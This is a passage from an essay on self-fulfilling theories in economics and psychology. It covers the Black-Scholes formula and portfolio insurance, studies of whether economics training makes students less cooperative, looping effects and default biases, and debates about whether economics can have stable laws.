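The exemption from Regulation T is good evidence for the second grade, since traders could borrow more if they followed the theory. The exchange's lawyer also recalled that the theory had made options respectable and that he never again heard anyone call them gambling. This evidence is weaker because it is one person's memory of why other people changed their minds. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, concludes that the new exchange directly caused the growth in trading and that the theory played a supporting role.

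The fall in pricing errors by the late 1970s fits the third grade. MacKenzie does not claim that traders could have made any formula true by using it. A pricing formula can survive its own use only if traders cannot make easy profits by betting against it. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave half the correct price, 3.98 instead of 7.97. Anyone who noticed could buy options at 3.98, hedge them and earn about 4 on each if volatility was 20 per cent. Sellers who relied on the formula would keep losing money until they abandoned it.

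### Portfolio insurance

The most important possible case of counterperformativity is portfolio insurance, which uses option theory to protect a fund against a fall in share prices. The fund sells shares or futures as the market falls, which copies the effect of puts without buying them.

Suppose a fund wants the same protection as owning a million shares, each with a one-year put option with a strike price of 100. With volatility of 20 per cent and an interest rate of zero, it should hold about 540,000 shares when the price is 100 and keep the rest of its money in safe bonds. If the price suddenly falls to 90, the fund should hold only about 335,000 shares, so it sells about 205,000. The theory assumes that these sales do not affect the price, but if many funds sell at once, the price falls further and they all have to sell again. If it reaches 80, each fund should hold only about 155,000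 shares.

In the 1987 crash, portfolio insurers sold mainly futures. MacKenzie notes that S&P 500 futures fell by 29 per cent on 19 October while the index fell by about 20 per cent, although the two should move together. The larger fall in futures is consistent with insurers' sales having deepened the crash. But other investors were selling too, and stock markets also fell sharply in countries where few funds used portfolio insurance.

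If portfolio insurance made the crash worse, and the crash caused the skew, then the use of option theory helped make option prices fit the theory less well. The formula's errors rose sharply between 1987 and 1988, which supports the idea that the crash caused the skew. It is much less certain that portfolio insurance made the crash worse. The errors also kept growing until at least 1992, which a single day's losses do not fully explain.

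After the crash, traders still used the formula to turn prices into implied volatilities, but they no longer expected those volatilities to be equal.

### Lowe's definition

MacKenzie suggests looking for Barnesian performativity by comparing the market before and after people adopt a theory, but accepts that a closer fit between the two could have other causes. Lowe's definition makes the right comparison. It counts science as self-fulfilling if its representations fit the world better than they would have if some practical use of them had not helped to change the world.

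Suppose option prices differed from the formula's prices by an average of 10 per cent in 1973 and 2 per cent in 1978. If cheaper trading alone would have reduced the gap to 6 per cent, then traders' use of the formula accounts for 4 of the 8 percentage points. If the gap would have fallen to 2 per cent anyway, the formula was not self-fulfilling. A theory can also be self-fulfilling while its fit gets worse. For example, the formula would still have been self-fulfilling in 1992 if the gap was 15 per cent but would have been 20 per cent had traders stopped using it.

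Lowe uses the philosopher Helen Longino's term "conformation" for this fit. The term covers similarity as well as literal truth, which suits a formula that is never exactly right. But Lowe leaves open how to measure conformation when a theory has several parts. After 1987, the assumption of cheap trading became more realistic while the prediction of equal implied volatilities became less accurate. Whether the theory as a whole fitted better or worse depends on how much weight each part gets.

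### Whether a theory can make itself true

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that the word confuses causing something with constituting it. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise. Publishing the Black-Scholes formula, by contrast, changed the market only because traders learned of the formula, used it to calculate prices and traded on them. Mäki adds that engineers use physics to build bridges, but nobody says that physics performs bridges.

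Mäki is right that people's actions do the causing, but this is an objection to the word "performativity", not to MacKenzie's history. MacKenzie's stronger grades of performativity concern the effects of using a theory, and Mäki says he is setting aside whether the evidence supports them. MacKenzie also notes that people can use a model without understanding or believing it, because others have built it into procedures and software. For example, a trader with one of Black's sheets only had to trust its numbers.

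Scholars continue to argue over the word "performativity". *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026) describes a literature review that found the concept at risk of losing coherence as it spread to more fields. Ortmann (2026) argues in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* that Mäki reads Austin too narrowly, because Austin came to treat even statements of fact as actions, which can have further effects on listeners.

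Ortmann also criticises MacKenzie's first two grades. Traders are part of the market, so they can hardly adopt a new model without changing the market at least slightly. The distinction is still useful if it refers to a particular outcome, such as prices, since traders could all carry the sheets and still pay the same prices.

Ortmann proposes three categories instead. Science is generically performative if communicating it affects the world, and reflexively performative if that effect changes how accurate the science is. It is constitutively performative if the statement itself creates the fact, as when someone says "I resign". An economist's statement that a bank is unstable is reflexive if it causes a run. If the law let an official make a bank insolvent by declaring it so, the declaration would be constitutive. The Black-Scholes formula belongs in the reflexive category, which covers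 both its better fit in the 1970s and any contribution its use made to the worse fit after 1987.

### Whether the formula was simply right

A more serious objection is that the formula was roughly correct from the start and traders gradually learned this. MacKenzie replies that prices fit the formula less well after 1987, which should not have happened if traders had discovered the correct way to price options. Rubinstein considered whether the formula was still right and the market wrong. If so, traders could have made large profits by selling index options with low strikes and buying those with high strikes. He did not test this, but thought it very unlikely that traders had failed to take such profits.

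MacKenzie's reply shows that the formula is not always correct, but the formula may still have been a good approximation while traders expected prices to move smoothly, and a worse one after the crash led them to expect jumps. If so, arbitrage kept prices near the formula before the crash and traders sensibly moved away from it afterward, and the theory need not have been self-fulfilling in either period.

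Mixon adds that traders were already valuing and hedging options before 1973, and that the new model formalised and refined what they did. MacKenzie's own history gives the example of Edward Thorp, a mathematician who had been trading warrants, a kind of call option, and hedging them with shares in almost the same proportions as Black and Scholes prescribed. He had also tried a similar pricing formula, which he described as "guesswork not proof". Traders like Thorp might have moved prices towards the model's without Black and Scholes. But Thorp was using a theory too, so his example does not show that prices would have converged without one.

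Cheaper trading is another possible cause. Fixed commissions at American brokers ended in May 1975, during the years when the pricing errors seem to have shrunk. Lower costs would have helped arbitrageurs whatever method they used to value options.

The sheets' mistakes could help separate these explanations. Suppose a sheet used a volatility of 20 per cent for a share, but other evidence available to traders pointed to 25 per cent. The sheet's price for the one-year option would be 7.97, while the price based on 25 per cent would be 9.95. If market prices moved towards 7.97 when the sheet came out, traders were following the sheet. If they stayed near 9.95, arbitrage was correcting the sheet's mistake.

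Researchers could also compare options on shares that the sheets covered with options on similar shares that the sheets omitted. If implied volatilities converged first for the covered shares, the formula's use probably contributed. If they converged for both groups at the same time, when commissions fell, cheaper trading would be the better explanation.

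## How learning about economics and psychology changes behaviour

In the cases so far, people used new knowledge to pursue aims they already had. The wheat growers, for example, wanted a profit both before and after they read the forecast. But learning a theory might also change what people want or what they think is acceptable. A student who hears every week that rational people act in their own interest may start to do the same.

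Learning economics can change people's behaviour by changing what they expect of others, without changing their aims. Suppose a student cleans a shared kitchen because she thinks her flatmates will do their part. If an economics course convinces her that they won't, she may stop cleaning, even though she would still prefer everyone to do their share. Researchers also have to allow for self-selection, since selfish people may be more likely to study economics.

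### Public goods

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including free riders, who pay nothing towards it. Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, tested how much people would contribute to one. In the basic experiment, 32 high school students in Wisconsin each received 225 tokens and were told they belonged to a group of 80. A token they kept earned them 1 cent. A token they gave to a common fund earned the group about 2.2 cents, which all 80 members shared equally. If everyone gave everything, each would earn $4.95 instead of $2.25. But for each 1-cent token a student gave, that student got back less than 0.03 cents.

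Marwell and Ames asked a panel of experts what economic theory predicted, and five of the six who answered said people would contribute nothing or almost nothing. The high school students contributed 42 per cent of their tokens, and most groups in later versions gave between 40 and 60 per cent. The exception was a group of 32 graduate students in their first semester of economics, who gave 20 per cent. The doubled value of their tokens probably does not explain the difference, because other students contributed 47 per cent at the same stakes.

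Only two of the economics students could name the theory behind the experiment, which suggests that their graduate courses had not taught them to free ride. Marwell and Ames left open whether training in economics makes people free ride or people already inclined to free ride choose economics. The economists were also older than the high school students and probably mostly men, and men tend to cooperate less in such experiments.

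### The prisoner's dilemma

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, controlled for sex and age in a prisoner's dilemma experiment. In the game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get $2 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays $1 more, whatever the other player does.

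In prisoner's dilemma games run by Frank and colleagues, economics majors defected in 60.4 per cent of their choices and other students in 38.8 per cent. After adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game, the gap was about 17 percentage points. When players could make each other unenforceable promises to cooperate, the gap nearly vanished, with defection rates of 28.6 per cent for economics majors and 25.9 per cent for other students.

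To look for an effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared students at different stages of their degrees. These are the defection rates when players could not make promises:

| | First and second years | Third and fourth years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |

The gap in cooperation between economics students and other students was 20 points in the early years of study and about 30 in the later ones. It was wider in the later years because older students in other subjects cooperated more than younger ones, while economics students cooperated about as much in both age groups. Economics courses might have prevented a similar rise among economics students. But the older and younger students were different people, so the table cannot show how anyone changed.

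Frank and colleagues also asked students what they would do if they knew their partner was going to cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58 per cent said they would defect, compared with 34 per cent of students outside economics. Different expectations about the partner cannot explain this gap, because the question fixed what the partner would do. This is the best evidence in the study that the two groups had different aims. However, the question was hypothetical, and the gap could have existed before the students came to university.

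### Lost letters

Economics students may treat a game as a test of whether they know the right answer, and behave differently elsewhere. For *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen therefore left 64 unsealed, stamped envelopes in classrooms at George Washington University, half before advanced economics classes and half before advanced classes in other subjects. Each envelope held ten $1 bills and a note saying that the money repaid a loan.

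Finders returned 18 of the 32 letters left in economics classes (56 per cent) and 10 of the 32 left in other classes (31 per cent). The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a few letters either way would have changed the result. Yezer and colleagues did not know who had picked up the envelopes, so they could not adjust for sex or age, or separate the effect of studying economics from differences in who chooses to study it. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that students who defect in laboratory games will keep a stranger's money.

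Surveys are even less reliable. Frank and colleagues asked students, at the start and end of a semester, whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100 or point out a billing error in their favour. More students moved towards less honest answers in an economics class that emphasised the prisoner's dilemma than in a second economics class or an astronomy class. Yezer and colleagues put the same questions to four classes of their own and found no consistent change. They also found that students overstated their honesty. Students put their chance of returning the $100 at 68 per cent on average, but finders returned only 44 per cent of the actual letters. If a course made students more candid, their survey answers would therefore suggest that it had made them less honest.

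### Donations in Zurich

Every semester, students at the University of Zurich had to decide whether to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for needy students and 5 to a fund for foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) uses the university's records of 96,783 decisions made by 28,586 students between 1998 and 2001. Students in economics and business gave to at least one fund 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for other students.

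Much of the gap existed before teaching began. Before attending any lectures, 68.0 per cent of first-year economics and business students gave in their first decision, compared with 72.8 per cent of other first-year students. The less generous students were mainly those who went on to specialise in business. In the first two years, before students chose between the two subjects, future business students gave 61 per cent of the time and future economists 73 per cent.

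Frey and Meier found no statistically significant effect of training when they compared each student's decisions with that student's earlier ones. This comparison removes the influence of any trait that stays constant, such as a generous character. A simpler comparison between stages of study had seemed to show an effect, with the move to the advanced stage associated with an extra fall of 6.9 percentage points among economics and business students. But students had to pass an exam to reach that stage, and those who passed may have been less generous all along.

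This method uses only the 7,129 students who changed their minds at least once, and its margin of error is wide. For a student who would otherwise give half the time, the estimated effect per semester implies that eight extra semesters of economics would lower this to about 45 per cent, but the margin of error runs from about 34 to 57 per cent. Frey and Meier's results are strong evidence of selection and weaker evidence that training has no effect. The donations were also small, and students might behave differently if more money were at stake.

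### More recent studies

Bauman and Rose (2009), in *Why Are Economics Students More Selfish than the Rest?*, tracked students' donations at the University of Washington and the economics courses each student took. Ifcher and Zarghamee report that Bauman and Rose found a selection effect but no training effect among economics majors. Non-majors who took economics courses did become less generous over three years. Perhaps the majors already behaved as the courses would have taught them to.

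*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a study of 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who played games for real money at the start and end of a semester. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics, the course most reliant on the assumption of self-interest, and the others were taking nutrition. The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, but the two groups changed by similar amounts. King's College London's *Does studying economics make you more self-centred?* (2024) reports that the course had close to zero effect on altruism and reciprocity. The economics students had probably already taken an introductory course, so the study could have missed any earlier effect.

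China's university admissions allow a cleaner comparison over a longer period. If the cutoff for an economics degree is 600 points, an applicant with 601 gets in, while one with 599 has to study something else, though both wanted to study economics and are otherwise much alike. Lin (2022), in *Three Essays on Development in China*, reports a study with Binkai Chen and Ao Wang that compared students just above and below such cutoffs at a university in Beijing. Those who studied economics or business were no less generous in games, but they expected other people to be more selfish. They also made fewer mistakes about probability and were more willing to take any small gamble that paid on average.

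This suggests that the courses changed students' expectations and reasoning but not their aims. Expectations can still affect cooperation. In the study by Frank and colleagues, nearly everyone, economist or not, said they would defect against a partner who was certain to defect. Graduates who expect selfishness and mostly deal with each other may therefore defect and confirm their expectations, even though each would have preferred to cooperate.

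Some evidence suggests that economics training makes people more self-interested. Ifcher and Zarghamee gave randomly chosen participants a short economics lesson, and their play became more self-interested. Random assignment rules out selection, but the participants played straight after the lesson and may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. In *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) compared business and social work students in Berlin, using data from 2010. In games about dividing money, first-term business students were about twice as likely as first-term social work students to keep everything, and final-term business students about three times as likely. Petersen and colleagues conclude that selection and training matter about equally. But they compared different students at each stage, as Frank and colleagues had, and the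 misleading 6.9-point fall in Zurich came from such a comparison.

Much of the difference between economics students and others comes from who chooses to study economics. The best-designed long-term studies find little or no change in generosity among students who specialise in it.

### Institutions, norms and language

Economics could also change people who have never taken a course in it. In 2005 Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, who study organisations, argued that economics makes its assumptions about people come true by shaping institutions, norms and language.

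A manager who believes that staff will slack off when nobody is watching may install cameras and pay only for measured output. Staff who used to take pride in their work may then do only what the cameras record, which the manager takes as proof that they needed watching. An experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000 shows how incentives can change behaviour in this way. Six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections nearly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, while there was no such rise at four centres without a fine. This contradicted the simple economic prediction that a fine would reduce lateness. But the parents had apparently begun to treat lateness as something they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers, and so behaved more like the self-interested customers in a textbook.

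Norms can change when people learn a theory that implies a duty is irrational. One vote almost never decides an election, so someone who considers only their own interests has little reason to vote. André Blais and Robert Young explained this argument to Canadian students for 10 to 12 minutes during a national election campaign. According to Frey and Meier, the explanation lowered the students' turnout by 7 percentage points. Blais and Young attributed the fall to a weaker sense of duty, so the lesson may have changed a norm as well as expectations, at least for the length of the campaign.

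The evidence on language is more ambiguous. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross found that about two-thirds of American students cooperated at first in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game", but only about one-third did when the same game was called the "Wall Street Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2012, but it vanished when the players moved in turn and the second could see what the first had done. The name seems to have changed what players expected from each other. If it had changed how much they wanted to cooperate, it should still have had an effect when they moved in turn.

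Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in 2009 that objective reality and human nature limit how far a false theory can fulfil itself. If a company treats its staff as purely selfish when they are not, it will lose good workers, and its managers will have a reason to reconsider their assumption. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton answered in *How and why theories matter* (2009) that, on this view, only true theories could affect the social world, and self-fulfilling prophecies would be short-lived "noise". They accepted that not every theory can confirm itself, but held that some can.

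The evidence partly supports each side. Even the economics graduate students gave away a fifth of their tokens, when the theory predicted roughly nothing, so human nature does seem to limit how far a theory can change behaviour. But a theory can bring people closer to its predictions without making them exactly true, which is enough under Lowe's definition of self-fulfilling science. In Haifa, the parents' behaviour also did not correct itself when the fine ended, though the experiment lasted only 20 weeks. Felin and Foss's argument is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and are easy to notice. It is weaker where mistakes are hard to notice, as when a manager who always watches the staff never finds out how they would have worked unwatched.

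### Enlightenment and looping effects

Learning about a psychological theory may help people escape the behaviour it describes. In *Social Psychology as History* (1973), Kenneth Gergen called this an "enlightenment effect". He argued that people who know a psychological principle can choose not to act as it predicts, and that those who value their freedom may defy it on purpose. If so, findings in social psychology describe a particular period more than a permanent human nature.

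Psychologists had found that people are less likely to help a stranger when other bystanders do nothing. In 1978, Arthur Beaman and colleagues tested whether teaching students about this finding would change their behaviour. Two weeks after a lecture on the research, about 43 per cent of the students who had heard it stopped to help a man who seemed to be in trouble, although another bystander ignored him. Of those who had not heard it, 25 per cent stopped. The lecture weakened the regularity, but most of the students who heard it still walked past.

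Barry Schlenker replied to Gergen in 1974 that a general principle can survive while its particular effects change. For example, people may take their cue from others when they are unsure what is happening, and a lecture may teach students that other bystanders are a poor guide in an emergency. The students then behave differently, but the principle still holds, and psychologists can add what people know to its conditions. This is a good answer if psychologists can say in advance which knowledge will matter and by how much. If they add the condition only after a prediction has failed, no result could count against the principle.

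Ian Hacking's looping effects start with a classification instead of a prediction. Experts describe a kind of person, the people they describe react, and the experts then have to revise their description. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. The first patients in the modern wave of diagnoses typically had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, and doctors came to expect this.

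Something similar could happen with an economic category. Suppose a government begins to classify people as "long-term unemployed" after 12 months without work. Some people who get the label may conclude that no employer wants them and stop looking for work. Others may take a poor job in the eleventh month to avoid the label. The group would then differ from the one economists studied before the label existed.

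Hacking's history shows that a category and the people in it can change together, but it does not isolate the cause. Therapists also learned the new description and may have looked for more personalities or suggested them to patients. To measure how much of the change came from patients' own reactions, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not learn of the diagnosis.

### Defaults and biases that people know about

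A default is the option people get if they do nothing. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that when one American company began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of similar employees who had to sign up themselves. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50 to about 75 per cent.

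Defaults seem to influence people even when they are told about them. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they were dying, with either prolonging life or comfort as the default. Some participants learned about the default before they chose, and others afterwards, when they could revise their answers. In both cases the default still affected their choices. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found the same with real money in 2018. Students could give part of €10 to climate protection, with a default of €8. Telling them that the default might influence them, or what it was for, made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

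Telling people about a default would have little effect if they stay with it because it saves them effort, or because they take it as a recommendation. An employee who learns why the company chose automatic enrolment still has to fill in a form to leave, and may be glad to be in the plan. Disclosure is a reason to switch mainly for people who dislike the default and had not noticed it.

Knowing about a bias may not help people avoid it, even when they want to. In anchoring, people's answers shift towards a number that has nothing to do with the question. Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned participants about this in 1996, but the number still affected their estimates. People cannot easily tell how far a number has moved their judgement, so they don't know how much to correct for it.

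Practice reduces people's biases more than a warning does. In two experiments that Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015, people either played a computer game that gave them feedback on their own biases or watched a training video. The games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19 per cent at both times. These are substantial effects for a single session, though most of the bias may remain. The tests also resembled the training, but in 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues found that similar training improved business students' decisions in a case study that did not mention bias.

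Knowledge therefore weakens a regularity most when people would rather behave differently, can recognise the situation and know what to do instead. The students who heard the lecture on bystanders met all three conditions, as do traders who read about a profitable anomaly. A default can still work after people learn about it because they are content with it, and anchoring can persist because they cannot tell when it is affecting them. Even when traders cannot overcome a bias, arbitrage may stop it from affecting market prices.

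## Whether economics can have stable laws

In the strictest sense, a law holds everywhere and always, and few economists claim to have found one. The dispute is over whether economics can have anything close to such a law when people can learn of a regularity and act on it. Some sceptics argue that economic events depend on discoveries nobody can foresee, and others argue that they depend on beliefs that economic theories keep changing. Most defenders accept that economic laws have exceptions but still think the laws are worth having.

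### Popper on discoveries nobody can foresee

Karl Popper used the word "historicism" for theories that claim to foretell the course of history from its laws or trends. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's case against them, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.
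3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism fails.

Anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery today would already have made it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply and bring mass starvation. Malthus could not have known how much people would learn about producing food.

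The argument works against predictions that depend on what a discovery will be, but not all predictions do. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. It did so for decades, although nobody in 1965 could have designed the chips of 2000. (Chipmakers planned their research around Moore's forecast, so it was probably partly self-fulfilling.)

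Popper also accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. McDonough gives the example of predicting that a particular tax cut will lead to growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next year, barring catastrophes. Most economic theories are conditional in this way, so Popper's argument does not rule them out. But reflexivity can still affect them. One of Popper's examples of a social law was that a country cannot have full employment without inflation. This resembles the Phillips curve, which shifted once people came to expect inflation. The effect of a tax cut also depends on whether people think it will last.

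### MacIntyre on generalisations with exceptions

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre drew a broader conclusion in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972). He argued that attempts to explain society scientifically are bound to fail, because scientific explanation requires a certain kind of predictability that the things social scientists study do not have.

MacIntyre developed the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He observed that social scientists keep their generalisations despite known counterexamples, and cannot say exactly where the generalisations apply. Dallas Baptist University's study guide, *After Virtue, 3rd edition: Outline and Commentary*, lists his four sources of unpredictability: people invent new concepts, do not know their own future decisions, hide their plans from rivals as players do in a game, and are subject to pure chance. MacIntyre's example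 of a new concept, repeated in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, is the wheel, which no one could have predicted without inventing it.

The weaker premise is that explanation requires predictability. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, distinguishes forecasting the future from deducing the observable consequences of a theory. Biologists cannot forecast how a species will evolve, but in 1859 Charles Darwin deduced that fossils must exist in rocks older than any then known to contain them. Researchers found such fossils in the 1950s and 1960s. Counterexamples also occur outside social science. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never get it.

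MacIntyre accepted that parts of social life are predictable, such as schedules and statistical regularities. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), the philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of MacIntyre's argument but thought it did not need to appeal to unpredictability. He thought many events are hard to predict because people's interpretations of themselves help make those events what they are.

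### Giddens on concepts that enter ordinary life

The sociologist Anthony Giddens (1984) described a "double hermeneutic", meaning that interpretation happens twice in social science. Researchers have to learn how people already understand their activities before forming concepts of their own. People can then adopt the researchers' concepts, which changes what the researchers are studying.

Statisticians developed the consumer price index to measure inflation, but it now also affects wages, because some employers and unions use it to set them. Suppose a contract raises pay each year by the same percentage as the index. If statisticians change their method and measured inflation falls from 4 to 3 per cent, wages rise by 3 per cent instead of 4, even though shop prices are the same under either method.

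Giddens inferred that generalisations about society hold only while people's knowledge stays roughly the same. The wage contract supports this, since the link between pay and the index began with the contract. But it also shows that an economic concept can create a more precise regularity than the one economists started with, because wages follow the index exactly for as long as the contract lasts.

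### Soros on fallible beliefs

The investor George Soros, a former student of Popper's, wrote the opening essay for a 2013 symposium on reflexivity in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. He argues as follows:

1. People never perfectly understand an economy in which they take part. Soros calls this fallibility.
2. They act on their imperfect views and so change the economy.
3. The facts are then partly a product of people's views, and cannot serve as an independent check on them.
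4. Economists therefore cannot test universal laws as physicists do.

The third step is too strong. People's views can influence the facts and still turn out to be plainly wrong. How wrong they look depends on b, the slope of the reaction function R. If P* is the equilibrium, the error people see is

P − R(P) = (1 − b)(P − P*).

In the wheat market, where b is −0.5, growers whose forecast is 2 away from the equilibrium price miss the actual price by 3, so their own reaction makes the mistake more obvious. In the stock-like laboratory markets, where b was about 0.95, participants whose forecast was 20 away would have missed by only about 1. Soros's argument is therefore strong only where expectations almost confirm themselves, as they can in asset markets.

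Soros applies his ideas to booms and busts, which he thinks need both a real trend and a misconception about it. In his account, a complete cycle has these stages:

1. A trend begins, and few people notice.
2. People notice it, and their expectations strengthen it.
3. A setback tests the trend. If the trend survives, people believe in it more firmly.
4. Expectations move further and further from reality.
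5. People begin to doubt, but carry on buying.
6. The trend reverses. Prices fall faster than they rose, partly because people who borrowed have to sell.
7. Pessimism goes too far, and prices partly recover.

His simplest example is a housing boom. The trend is easier credit, and the misconception is that the value of a house does not depend on how much banks will lend against it. Suppose buyers have savings of 25, can borrow 75 per cent of a house's last valuation, and bid all they have. At a valuation of 100 they can pay 25 + 75, so the price stays at 100. If banks start lending 85 per cent, the price rises to 110, then 118.5, then about 126, and would eventually settle near 167. Few borrowers default while prices are rising, because anyone in trouble can sell. Banks may therefore think lending has become safer and lend even more. If they later go back to 75 per cent, the price falls towards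 100, and some borrowers owe more than their houses are worth.

Each step in this example follows a simple rule, so a boom can be reflexive and still follow laws. An analyst who knew how much banks would lend could work out where prices were heading, but it is much harder to know when banks will change how much they lend.

Soros's boom-bust sequence is hard to refute because he gives no dates and says that a boom can end at any stage. He accepts that his theory is pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards, but says the same of the theory that markets are efficient. He also points to his success as a trader, which is weak evidence because a good trader can have a mistaken theory. Parts of the sequence can be tested, however. Researchers could check across many booms whether lending standards loosen as prices rise, and whether prices usually fall faster than they rose.

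Soros also quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that if all changes followed laws that everyone knew, nobody could make a profit or loss. Since people do make profits, Soros concludes that economics has no such laws. But Knight's argument rules out only the possibility that all changes follow such laws. For example, everyone knows that demand for heating oil rises in winter, and it still does. Traders cannot profit from knowing this because autumn prices already allow for it.

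Beinhocker, who contributed to the same symposium, objects that Soros compares economics with an imaginary kind of physics. Atoms did not form until about 379,000 years after the Big Bang, so even the laws of chemistry have not always applied. On this view, economists need only find regularities that last long enough to test. In a postscript, Soros concedes that drawing a sharp line between natural and social science could do more harm than good in the long run.

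Beinhocker is right that a law need not be eternal. The laws of chemistry had nothing to apply to before there were atoms, which is different from failing. But atoms have behaved no differently since chemists published their theories, whereas publishing an economic regularity can end it by changing how people behave.

One of Beinhocker's own examples survives this test fairly well. Large movements in share prices follow a power law, which makes them much more common than a bell curve would. If the exponent is 3, a typical estimate, a movement twice as large is eight times rarer. Investors who know this cannot tell which way the next large movement will go. They can charge more for options, as they did after the 1987 crash, but this does not stop large movements from happening. (Beinhocker adds that the power law refutes the efficient market hypothesis. It refutes only versions that assume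 a bell curve, since a market can have large movements that nobody can predict.)

### Laws with exceptions and limits

In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill argued that a science of human nature was possible. Salmon's *Explanation in the Social Sciences* explains that Mill saw thoughts and feelings as causes of action, and believed researchers could study them by the same methods as physical causes. Mill compared the subject to the study of tides. Scientists understand the pull of the sun and moon, but local winds and the shape of the seabed also affect the water, so no tide exactly matches the calculation.

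Mill held that an economic law states a tendency, which still operates when other causes outweigh it. Suppose a tax on wine alone would cut sales by 5 per cent, and rising incomes alone would increase them by 8 per cent. Together, they raise sales by about 3 per cent. The law that taxes reduce sales still holds, because sales would have risen by 8 per cent without the tax. People's reaction to a published theory can be treated as one more cause.

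Critics reply that such laws are either false or empty. "People buy less of a good when its price rises" is false because there are exceptions. If an economist adds "unless something interferes", the statement becomes empty, because any exception counts as interference. Earman and Roberts discuss this dilemma, which the philosopher Marc Lange posed in 1993. In a separate paper, Roberts argues that there are no social-scientific laws, and treats this as a reason to stop defining science as the search for laws rather than as a criticism of social science.

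The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992), proposed conditions for telling a useful inexact law from an empty one. It must be the kind of statement that could be a law. It must be reliable once economists allow for known interferences. Adding qualifications must make it more reliable or extend its range, and when it fails, economists must usually be able to identify what interfered. The Phillips curve meets the condition about qualifications, since adding expected inflation improved it. But blaming an unexplained failure on "expectations" without measuring them does not meet the last condition.

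In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright argues that regularities appear only where a stable enough arrangement of parts produces them, in physics as well as economics. She calls such an arrangement a "nomological machine", from the Greek word for law. The British money demand equation for M3 fits her account, because it held only until the 1971 reform dismantled the arrangement behind it, even though people still preferred higher interest to lower.

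Cartwright's account explains why a regularity can break even when the motives behind it stay the same. It is less useful for forecasting, because economists often discover which part of an arrangement mattered only after that part has changed.

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), asks what changes a relationship would hold under, rather than whether it is a law. He calls a relationship that holds under some changes invariant, and invariance comes in degrees. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, but only until the weight permanently deforms it. In the worked example of the Phillips curve, the line fitted to past data held under small, random changes in inflation but not under a lasting rise from 2 to 6 per cent. The equation that included expected inflation held under both. It would probably fail if inflation reached 1,000 per cent, because firms and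 workers would stop agreeing on wages a year in advance.

Mitchell reached a similar view from biology, arguing against a sharp division between laws and accidents. Woodward's approach is useful for studying reflexivity because economists can treat publication as one more change that might disrupt a relationship. A relationship might still hold after a tax reform but not after the publication of an article about that relationship, or the reverse.

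### Adding the reaction to the theory

If people react to a theory in a regular way, economists can try to include that reaction in the theory. Grunberg and Modigliani did this for forecasts, and Schlenker made a similar argument about psychology in reply to Gergen. But people can also learn the enlarged theory, and may react to it in turn.

A guessing game shows both the problem and a partial solution. John Maynard Keynes compared share trading to a contest in which people guess what others will choose. In a simple version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the first-round average was about 37.

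Suppose an economist publishes this figure. A player who believes it should pick 25, and if many do, the average falls. If the economist allows for this and publishes 25, believers should pick 17, and if 17 is published, they should pick 11. The process ends only at 0, the one forecast that comes true if everyone believes it. But 0 is a poor forecast for people who have not reasoned this far. When the *Financial Times* ran the game for its readers in 1997, the average was about 19.

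The economist can do better by including how many people know the theory. Suppose a share s of players know it and pick two-thirds of the true average, A, while the rest still average 37. Then

A = 37(1 − s) + (2/3)sA, so A = 37(1 − s)/(1 − 2s/3).

If half the players know the theory, the average is 27.75 and the informed players pick 18.5. If three-quarters know it, the average is 18.5. As more players learn the formula for the average, the average changes but the formula still holds, because it already assumes that informed players respond correctly to the average.

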